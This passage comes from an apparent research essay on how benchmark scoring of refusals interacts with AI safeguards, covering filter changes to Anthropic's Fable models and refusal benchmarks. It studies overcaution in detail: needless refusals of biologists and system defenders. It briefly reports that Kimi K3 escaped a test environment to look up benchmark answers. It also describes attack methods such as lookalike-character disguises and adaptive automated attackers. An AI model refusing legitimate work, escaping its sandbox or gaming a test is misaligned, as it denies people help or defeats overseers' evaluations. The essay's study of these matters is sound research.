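Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the filter on them. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a fallback model. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for research.

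The second change came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reports that its new cybersecurity safeguards mistakenly block 60% fewer harmless requests. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

Anthropic acknowledges that the 60% drop in blocks comes partly from a change of policy, because it now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If, for example, the old filter blocked 100 requests and 30 of them asked for such a search, allowing those searches would remove 30 blocks without making the filter any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The filter would then have to avoid only 30 other blocks to reach 60%. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the drop came from the policy change.

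Anthropic measures the 60% drop in interventions per session against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which seems to mean the stricter July filter. Some of the drop may therefore just undo the increase in July. That can't explain all of it, though, because Anthropic writes in the system card that Fable 5.1 also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

Anthropic also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct blocks as well as mistakes. In September, it was the drop in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which is the relevant measure of needless refusals.

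Anthropic still sends requests for penetration testing, writing attacks and searching compiled programs for flaws to an older model. It treats compiled programs differently from source code because attackers usually have only the compiled version, while defenders have the source. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker tried to misuse the model for coding. According to paddo, the fallback answered 95% of the attacker's requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 99% for Fable 5. The filter therefore still caught nearly all of the attacker's requests, while ordinary users saw far fewer interventions.

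### Customer complaints and benchmark scores

Anthropic's September announcement describes Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Other evidence supports this explanation. In June, Anthropic had acknowledged that many users complained that the safeguards were "overly broad". Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

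Anthropic had also shown that it would change a safeguard quickly when users objected. At launch, users couldn't tell when one set of safeguards on Fable 5 had acted. In an apology that Willison quoted on June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week. If anything, the change made refusals easier for evaluators to count.

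By late summer, customers who disliked the filters could also switch to another Anthropic model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 5 as addressing many complaints about Fable 5, including its blocks on harmless science questions. Opus 5 cost less, had no fallback for biology, and scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point more than Fable 5 with its fallback.

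There is some evidence, though weaker, that benchmark scores motivated the changes. The notes to Anthropic's September results say that interventions "likely" lowered the performance of both Fable models, so Anthropic knew that the filters were probably reducing its scores. It also made the changes after Vals AI and Mercor had published the effect of the filters. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its new filter to narrow the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. ProgramBench, which the June filter had blocked completely, became usable again.

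Still, the changes are more consistent with responding to customers than with pursuing benchmark scores. Anthropic unblocked questions about symptoms and lab results, which patients ask but which are mostly absent from hard science benchmarks. It kept blocking research biology and working attacks, which specialist benchmarks test directly. A company that cared mainly about those scores would have done roughly the opposite.

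The September results table is also weak evidence that Anthropic's main purpose in changing the filter was not to raise the score. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score with the older, less precise filter and published it on the day the new filter came out. If it had mainly wanted a higher score, it would have had good reason to rerun the test first, although it may have run out of time.

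There wasn't much to gain on that test either. If the new filter also triggered 60% less often on benchmark tasks, it would recover about 3 of the 5.1 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed Mythos 5.1. Better training had added far more points. Mythos 5.1 scored 61%, 16 points above Mythos 5, and filters affected neither score.

A developer can also recover points by changing how it scores refusals. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any task that triggered a safeguard, but let a fallback model complete such tasks for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5.1 is clearly stronger on other tests, but some of this increase may come from the scoring change. Anthropic disclosed the difference in a note under the table.

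Complaints were probably the main reason for the cuts, and scores may have contributed. Before most of the complaints could have reached it, Anthropic had already said that the filters were stricter than ideal, and in June it told Axios that it was working to improve them. It would therefore probably have loosened them eventually even if no evaluator had scored a refusal as zero.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the loss of a skill

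The Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately accepted a lower score on a hacking test. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It kept general coding in both. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

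Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, using an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
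| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Because of the cuts, the model scored below DeepSeek's open-weight model, which it would otherwise have beaten. A developer that cared only about the score would not have made them. But Moonshot gave up little. The test was its own, so the lower score didn't appear on any public leaderboard, and the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. It also still did very well at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

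Moonshot removed a skill rather than a willingness to help, but when refusals score zero, either change can lower a score by the same amount. The uncut version would also have scored 81% if it had refused about one task in ten and solved 90.5% of the others. Counting only answered tasks would have brought that score back to 90.5%, but it can't restore points for tasks that a model attempts and fails. A developer that makes its model safer in Moonshot's way would therefore gain nothing if evaluators stopped penalising refusals.

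Refusals would have been little use to Moonshot anyway, because people who download a model can run it without the developer's filter and retrain it to stop refusing. Kimi K3's existing refusals were also weak. In tests by American and British government evaluators, published by the US standards agency NIST, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even Anthropic, which doesn't release its weights, used a similar method for Opus 5 and kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

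Governments may have influenced Moonshot too, though the evidence is less direct than for Anthropic. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before that, so the proposal can't have prompted the decision, but the company may have expected such rules. The US government was also putting pressure on Moonshot, having accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 had also attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

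### Retraining a model and retuning a filter

All three of Anthropic's changes to Fable were to filters. Staff retrained the filters, which are AI systems themselves, but did not change Fable 5's weights in July or August. Fable 5.1 was a new model with a new filter, but Mythos 5.1 had the same weights, so comparing the two still shows the filter's effect. The three changes from 2025 and Moonshot's change were to the models.

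Changing a filter isn't always much quicker than training a model. Anthropic trained and tested its July filter in a little over two weeks. Training the largest Hermes 4 took 71,616 processor-hours, or about two weeks on the 192 processors that Teknium and colleagues used. The bigger difference is that a developer can restore an old filter, or switch a filter off for selected customers, without changing the model. Nous Research can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

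Researchers can also measure the effect of a filter more reliably than the effect of a change in training. When Anthropic changed only the filter in July, Mercor could test the same weights before and after and attribute the drop in score to the filter with some confidence. Llama 4 differed from Llama 3.3 in almost everything, so nobody outside Meta could isolate the effect of its change in refusals. We can therefore learn a lot from the 2026 cases about how filters affect scores, but very little about whether developers train models to refuse less because of scores.

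A filter also lets a developer avoid that choice by exempting vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. A developer without a separate filter has to teach the model itself when to refuse, so it can't exempt customers or evaluators as easily. If scores do push developers to weaken safeguards, the pressure may be greatest on these developers, and we know the least about them.

### Why motives are hard to establish

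Most of what we know about developers' reasons comes from their own announcements. A company looks good if it says it listened to its customers, but gains nothing by saying it weakened a safeguard to climb a leaderboard. That Anthropic didn't mention scores as a motive is therefore weak evidence that scores didn't matter. Its account of the July filter is more convincing, because it described a change that made its product worse and admitted that it thought the underlying problem was minor.

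Complaints and scores are also hard to separate. Mercor and Vals AI use Fable as customers do, and when they publish a ten-point drop, other customers read about it and may complain. A developer could then truthfully say it was responding to feedback, even though a benchmark prompted that feedback. Users' annoyance with refusals can also lead evaluators to look at them more closely.

Staff who release whichever test version scores highest may be choosing the one that refuses least, even if nobody at the company set out to reduce refusals. They would leave no statement of reasons, so only the company's records of which versions it tested and how each one scored could show that this had happened.

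The announced changes probably also overrepresent those that developers are proud of or that a government forced on them. Developers publicise large cuts in false alarms, but they could make a filter slightly less sensitive without telling anyone. Anthropic's invisible safeguards show that a company can run a filter without its users knowing when it acts, so users might not notice if the company loosened it.

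Espeland and Sauder learned why law schools changed their admissions by interviewing administrators, and researchers could likewise interview the staff who set filter thresholds. They could also use a change in a scoring rule as a natural experiment. If the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software began to leave refused tasks out of the score by default, researchers could check whether developers let their models' refusal rates rise on benchmarks that use Inspect, compared with those that don't.

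## Can needless refusals be removed without losing the needed ones?

Pressure to cut refusals does harm only if it removes needed refusals along with needless ones. Since 2023, researchers have studied how closely the two are linked, mostly by comparing how often models refuse a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones.

### Early tests of needless refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 harmful questions, made by changing as few words as possible, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". A model that answers every question gets a perfect score on the first set but fails the second.

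| Model | Harmless questions refused outright | Refused in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

With Meta's original system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's conversation), Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 questions about things like violence in video games, apparently because it reacted to single words. Mistral 7B refused almost nothing, but without the safety prompt it complied with even the worst requests. GPT-4 did well on both the harmful and the harmless questions. It refused all but one of the harmful questions. Of the 16 harmless questions it refused outright, 13 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

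Two developers changed their models' refusals after seeing results from XSTest, which scores both needless refusals and unsafe answers. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta dropped the system prompt in response to their early findings and other criticism. They also showed Mistral its model's unsafe answers, and shortly afterwards the company offered the version with the safety prompt. Each company corrected the kind of mistake its own model was making. The changes were minor, but they are more direct evidence that a test affected refusals than most of the developers' later announcements.

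XSTest soon became too easy, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*. They used a language model to write harmful requests and turn them into 80,000 harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. They also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models refused, and added 600 harmful ones for comparison.

Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The Claude models of the time refused the most prompts of both kinds, and the Mistral models accepted most prompts. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer harmless prompts than earlier versions did, but also fewer harmful prompts.

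Part of this correlation may come from mislabelled prompts. When Cui and colleagues compared the three models' votes with experts' judgements, the models had passed 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. If a tenth of the candidate prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be too, or roughly 1,450 of the 80,000. The true share was lower, but even a few hundred harmful prompts among the 80,000 would matter in a hard set of 1,000, because picking prompts that models refuse tends to pick the harmful ones. The test would count a cautious model's correct refusals of those prompts as needless.

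### Why the correlation does not prove a fixed trade-off

A developer can change a model's refusals by moving the threshold, which is how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it. Lowering the threshold adds both needless and needed refusals, and raising it removes both. The developer can also make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can reduce needless refusals while increasing needed ones. Differences in threshold produce a strong correlation between the two kinds of refusal across models, even when every developer's models are getting better at telling requests apart, as in this invented example.

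| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old, cautious | 95% | 60% |
| Old, moderate | 80% | 30% |
| Old, lenient | 60% | 10% |
| New, cautious | 97% | 12% |
| New, moderate | 85% | 6% |
| New, lenient | 70% | 2% |

Within each generation the rank correlation is exactly 1, yet every new model beats its predecessor on both measures. Across all six models, the correlation is about 0.49. OR-Bench's correlation of 0.89 therefore suggests that models in 2024 differed mostly in how cautious they were. It doesn't show that a developer must give up a needed refusal for every needless one it removes.

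Newer models show the same correlation, with clear exceptions. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts and found a correlation of 0.836 between handling harmful requests safely and refusing harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
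| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Claude 4.5 did better than GPT-4o at both answering harmless requests and handling harmful ones safely, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. Compared with Claude 3.5, its rate of answering harmless requests was 29 percentage points higher, and its rate of handling harmful ones safely was 6 points lower. It therefore lost some needed refusals, but far fewer than needless ones.

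The safety figures need some caution because Deniz and colleagues give a second set of scores from the same judge, and the two sets differ widely for some models. Gemma 3 27B, for example, scores 85.5% in one and 13.5% in the other. The comparison between Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o still holds, since they score 89.1% and 42.0% in the second set.

### Youden's J and the biology RefusalBench

Researchers can use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, to measure how well a model distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones, rather than just how often it refuses. J is the share of risky requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that refuses nothing.

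In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues used J in a biology test also called *RefusalBench*, which is unrelated to the one Nous Research wrote for Hermes 4 or to the earlier test of abstention. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set has the same protein-design task with three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. A consistent difference in refusals within a set should therefore come from the target. They gave the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had three other language models classify the answers.

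| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless refused | Risky refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

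Grok's J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19, although six models refused more prompts overall. Kimi refused the most prompts, but its J is only 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038 because it refused harmless and risky prompts almost equally often. By this measure, Kimi was hardly better than Llama, which refused almost nothing.

For Claude Opus 4.7, J is 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234, down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6. Going by the majority of the five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the 23, 21 were harmless and two were in the middle group. Anthropic could have undone the change without losing any refusals of risky prompts on this test.

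Scoring refusals as zero might therefore have pushed Anthropic in the right direction. On a capability benchmark made of similar harmless tasks, the switch from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would have cut the score by about 65% with no change in skill, and restoring it would have meant removing needless refusals. But Opus 4.6 already refused every risky prompt, so the test could not have shown an improvement in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 may have been better at stopping people who disguise their requests, which Weidener and colleagues didn't test.

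They also point out that 99.8% of the refusals from the four Anthropic models cited safety policy as the reason. That suggests a filter, or a small set of standard responses, more than case-by-case judgement. Their results describe what a customer gets through Anthropic's API, and the drop in J may have come from a change to a filter rather than to the model.

### What J leaves out

The ranking by J depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. The risky prompts in the biology test still describe legitimate research, such as a drug programme, so answering one isn't clearly a mistake. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse, and recalculated J with these as the risky group.

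| Model | J with risky research prompts | J with openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score goes from poor to excellent, and GPT-5.4 Mini's does the reverse. Opus 4.7 and Kimi score badly in both columns because they refuse so many harmless prompts. The top three models in the second column each refused at least 89% of the openly harmful prompts and less than 4% of the harmless ones. This is probably the study's best evidence that a model can keep needed refusals without many needless ones, at least when the danger is obvious. But 15 prompts is a small sample, and real attackers can be less open about what they want.

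Half-answers also count as answers in J. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied with 64% of the risky research prompts, typically by giving some help with warnings. Half of the 18 leading models (not counting Llama, the control) showed a similar pattern. A half-answer could be a full protocol with a disclaimer or a harmless change of subject, and Weidener and colleagues didn't assess how dangerous the half-answers were.

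J also gives equal weight to the two error rates, even though harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 biology requests are risky. Grok would refuse about 8 of those and 30 of the 990 harmless ones. Opus 4.6 would refuse all 10, but also about 330 harmless ones. That is roughly two more risky requests refused and 300 more harmless ones, so preferring Opus 4.6 makes sense only if answering one risky request is at least 160 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Many people would accept that ratio for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for most other requests.

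### Filters that react to wording

Wintermute and colleagues compared needed and needless refusals in longer tasks that AI agents carry out with data files and software. Their benchmark includes the 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but contain a hidden hazard. They ran every task three times with each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it as an agent.

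The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so their J would be negative. The correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.91, and in most combinations the provider's filter caused most of the refusals. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mainly react to wording. A routine antivenom task can trigger a filter because it mentions a toxin, while a blandly worded hazardous task gets past.

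If a filter works like this, making it less sensitive will remove both needed and needless refusals. A developer that did this to raise a score of zero would weaken the safeguard, even if it only wanted to help legitimate biologists. But it would lose less protection than the refusal rate suggests, because the filter was already missing many of the concealed hazards.

The test is deliberately hard for filters because its hazardous tasks avoid obvious warning words, while its routine tasks are full of them. The filter might still stop a careless attacker, who would probably use more obvious language. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so refusing one may reflect a strict policy rather than an error.

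Some evidence suggests that models could do better than the filters in front of them. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether to accept each task, the models rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% when they were simply given the tasks. The gain is small, and the filters blocked so many runs that few were left to compare.

Like filters, language models' own refusals can react to wording, and they affect people who defend computer systems as well as biologists. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the security team at Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The team analysed 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright.

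| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". They also refused more often when students explained that they had permission.

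These refusals are real failures, since everyone asking was a legitimate defender under attack. But the study includes no requests from attackers, so its data can't be used to calculate J or determine how many of the refusals a developer could safely remove. An attacker might send the same text as a student, in which case no model could treat the two differently based on the words alone.

Campbell suggests that authorisation should reach the model through the system around it instead of as a claim in the prompt. OpenAI's account verification, which preceded GPT-5.6 Sol's much higher score on Cybench, similarly gives the provider information that isn't in the request. However, it doesn't help defenders who can't get verified.

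People can also disagree about which refusals are needless. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority, such as an authoritarian government's censorship of a journalist. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. They discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases but still mostly declined to help.

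XSTest and OR-Bench wouldn't count these refusals as needless, because the users really do want to break a rule. Pattison and colleagues removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, but a model in real use has only the user's account and can't check it. Rival developers could reasonably disagree about whether to keep some of these refusals, and one that removed them could reasonably say that it had lost nothing of value.

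### More capability without less safety

Benchmarks reward skill as well as compliance, so it also matters whether changes that improve a model's scores weaken its refusals as a side effect. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four OpenAI models inside five agent systems for scientific work. Each system adds its own instructions, and typically tools and repeated steps, but doesn't change the model's weights. They measured accuracy on 50 questions from GPQA, the difficult science test, and sent 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. A request counted as answered if the system gave a harmful response in any of three attempts. For GPT-5.2 the results were:

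| System | GPQA accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 62% | 2% |
| with STELLA | 76% | 2% |
| with Biomni | 70% | 24% |
| with ChemToolAgent | 68% | 20% |
| with DrugAgent | 28% | 72% |

Safety fell in two systems that raised the GPQA score and in one that lowered it. STELLA raised the score most with no loss of safety, so a developer can apparently make a system better at science without making it answer more harmful requests. ChemToolAgent answered only three more of the 50 questions correctly than the model alone, and STELLA seven more, so the exact sizes of these gains mean little. The changes in safety for Biomni, ChemToolAgent and DrugAgent are much larger.

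STELLA's good result applies only to plain requests. When Lee and colleagues used an automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies, it succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 54% with STELLA. With the other four systems, it succeeded on 38% to 60%. A developer that tested only plain requests would have concluded that STELLA had kept GPT-5.5's safeguards intact.

The study also shows why counting refusals isn't enough to measure harm. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46% of the plain harmful requests, but the judges found a harmful answer in only 2.7% of attempts. With DrugAgent, its refusal rate fell to 8.7%, and harmful answers did not increase. Some of the replies that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been safe partial answers, and others failed attempts at harmful ones. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on models' failures for protection, since better models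 will fail less often.

### Experiments that cut refusals

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's refusals and measuring how the same model then responds to both harmless and harmful requests. Yuan, Nie and colleagues did this with four of Meta's Llama models in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025). Their benchmark, XSB, extends XSTest to 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. They tried three ways to make a model less sensitive to the words that trigger refusals, without retraining it: steering its attention, adding an instruction, and automatically rewording the prompt.

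All three methods made all four models answer more of the harmless prompts. In all twelve cases, the models also answered more of the harmful ones, by 1.5 to 15.5 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues describe the safety protections as robust in their abstract, but acknowledge in the text that the methods can weaken them. J for each case is the share of harmless prompts answered minus the share of harmful ones answered.

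| Model | J unchanged | Steering | Instruction | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.550 | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.547 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.234 | 0.151 | 0.230 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.287 |

Rewording improved J for three models and barely changed it for the fourth. With Llama 2 13B, it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 13.2% to 2.5%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 71.5% to 68.0%. Steering lowered J for three of the four models. Differences of a few hundredths in J may be noise, since 3.5 percentage points is only about eight harmful prompts. The models are also small and old, and they answered many harmful prompts to begin with, so the effects may not be the same size in the leading models of 2026.

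Changes to a real product show a similar pattern. Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards blocked far fewer harmless requests and still caught nearly all requests from an automated attacker, but the share of those requests that reached the stronger model rose from 1% to 5%.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, and it mostly concerns adding refusals. Cui and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bianchi and others, which found that including safety examples in fine-tuning made models safer but could make them reject harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Cui and colleagues also tested defences against attempts to get around refusals, and found that many worked well but made needless refusals much more common.

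None of these studies tested the worry about benchmarks directly by training a model to score well when refusals score zero, then measuring its refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues' figures give an idea of what might happen. Suppose a developer counts every refusal as a failure across all 580 XSB prompts and keeps whichever method leaves the fewest. The developer would choose steering for three of the four models, the same three in which steering made J worse. Llama 2 13B answers about 25 more prompts with steering than with rewording, a net result of 29 more harmful ones and four fewer harmless ones.

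## How to report refusal separately from capability

When a benchmark scores refusals as zero, nobody can tell from the score which refusals a developer removed. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting refusals and capability separately. They already have much of the data, because the record of each run shows which tasks the model solved, failed or refused. The remaining figures require an extra test or help from the developer.

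### A report card for one model

Model A, from the example at the start, refused 20 of 100 tasks and solved 60 of the other 80. Suppose the provider's filter blocked 16 of the 20 and the model itself refused the other four. The provider's fallback model solves half of the blocked tasks. The evaluator also sends Model A 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, then persuades the developer to turn off the filter for a second run.

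| Figure | Model A |
|---|---|
| Answered-only score | 75% (60 of 80) |
| API refusals | 16% |
| Model refusals | 4% |
| Deployed score without fallback | 60% |
| Deployed score with fallback | 68% |
| Possible range of capability | 60% to 80% |
| Score with the filter off | 70%, with 4% still refused |
| Matched harmful requests refused | 92% |
| Matched harmless requests refused | 14% |

Evaluators already use most of these figures. Tu and colleagues give answered-only scores with the number of tasks behind each one, Wintermute and colleagues separate API refusals from model refusals, and Vals AI publishes scores with and without a fallback. Anthropic gives scores with its filters on and off for a few tests. The matched requests follow *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety that pairs each of its 500 harmful prompts with a harmless version. The range of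 possible capability is new, and none of these evaluators publishes all the card's figures together.

With the fallback, Model A scores 68% instead of the 70% in the first example, because the four tasks that the model itself refuses still go unanswered. Splitting the refusals by source shows how many tasks a provider could recover by changing a filter or adding a fallback, and how many it could recover only by retraining the model.

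The two figures for matched requests are useful only together. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on requests disguised with lookalike characters, a common way of getting past safety training. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and Qwen2.5 7B refused 91%, which makes Llama look slightly safer. But Llama also refused 99% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 30% for Qwen. In plain text, Llama refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones, so the disguise had stopped it from telling them apart. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the harm gap, which is the same as Youden's J. For Model A it is 0.78.

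The card also needs a date. Anthropic changed its biology filter in August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), which made any biology refusal rate from June badly out of date.

Evaluators should also name the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks the day the model was released. On one of them, SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 generally refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for the harness. TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from an AI research group, lists more details to publish, including the system prompt, the number of repeated runs and the version of any model that acts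 as judge.

### How far the answered-only score can be off

The answered-only score is accurate only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the rest. Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of the tasks, solves a fraction *a* of those it attempts, and would solve a fraction *b* of those it refuses. If it attempted everything, it would score (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, so its answered-only score is too high by *r*(*a* − *b*). Model A's 75% is 5 points too high if it would solve half of the refused tasks, and 3 points too low if it would solve 90% of them.

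Tu and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in difficulty on their test, but refusals can still change the kind of work a test covers. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist drugs, and often refused to interpret variants in human genomes. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write routine analysis code. The answered-only score on such a benchmark therefore mostly measures routine data work. The model answered only seven of the 100 drug-development tasks in TxBench-PP. LatchBio found it quite difficult to compare the model with Opus 5 in numbers, and described individual tasks instead.

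An evaluator can estimate the range of scores a model could have gotten without refusing, even with no information about the refused tasks. Model A solved 60 of 100 tasks and refused 20, so if it had attempted them all, it would have solved between 60 and 80. In general, the range runs from the share solved to the share solved plus the share refused, so its width equals the refusal rate. Statisticians use the same worst-case reasoning when people don't answer a survey.

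Some results from earlier sections look quite different when reported as ranges. The first two rows use figures from Vals AI, and the last uses figures from Kassianik and colleagues.

| Model and test | Solved | Refused or passed to a fallback | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond | 110 of 198 | about 80 | 56% to 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | 28 of 262 | 195 | 11% to 85% |
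| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench | 11 of 117 | 106 | 9% to 100% |

On PentestEval, with six refusals in 648 runs, the range would be less than one point wide. On TxBench-PP, it would be at least 93 points wide, however good or bad the seven answers were.

When the ranges are wide, ranking the models requires an assumption about how they would have done on the tasks they refused. Model B solved 65 tasks and refused none. Model A is more skilled if it would solve at least six of the 20 tasks it refused, and it probably would, since it solved three-quarters of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's range is so wide that its score is almost no evidence of its skill, so the evaluator needs a different kind of test.

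### Testing with the safeguards off

The most direct way to narrow the range is to rerun the refused tasks without the safeguards. In the invented example, the developer turns off the filter and Model A solves 10 of the 16 tasks that the filter had blocked. It has now solved 70 tasks and refused four, so the range shrinks from 60–80 to 70–74. Model B scored 65, so Model A is more skilled on this test. Model A's answered-only score of 75% is above the new range because the blocked tasks were harder than the rest. The evaluator needs to rerun only the refused tasks, so the second run can be much cheaper than the first.

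Two versions of one Anthropic model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, allow this comparison on a large scale. On SWE-bench Pro, in which a model fixes problems in real software projects, Anthropic reports 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5 with its filters on. The filters barely lowered the score there, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gap was 3.7 points even with a fallback.

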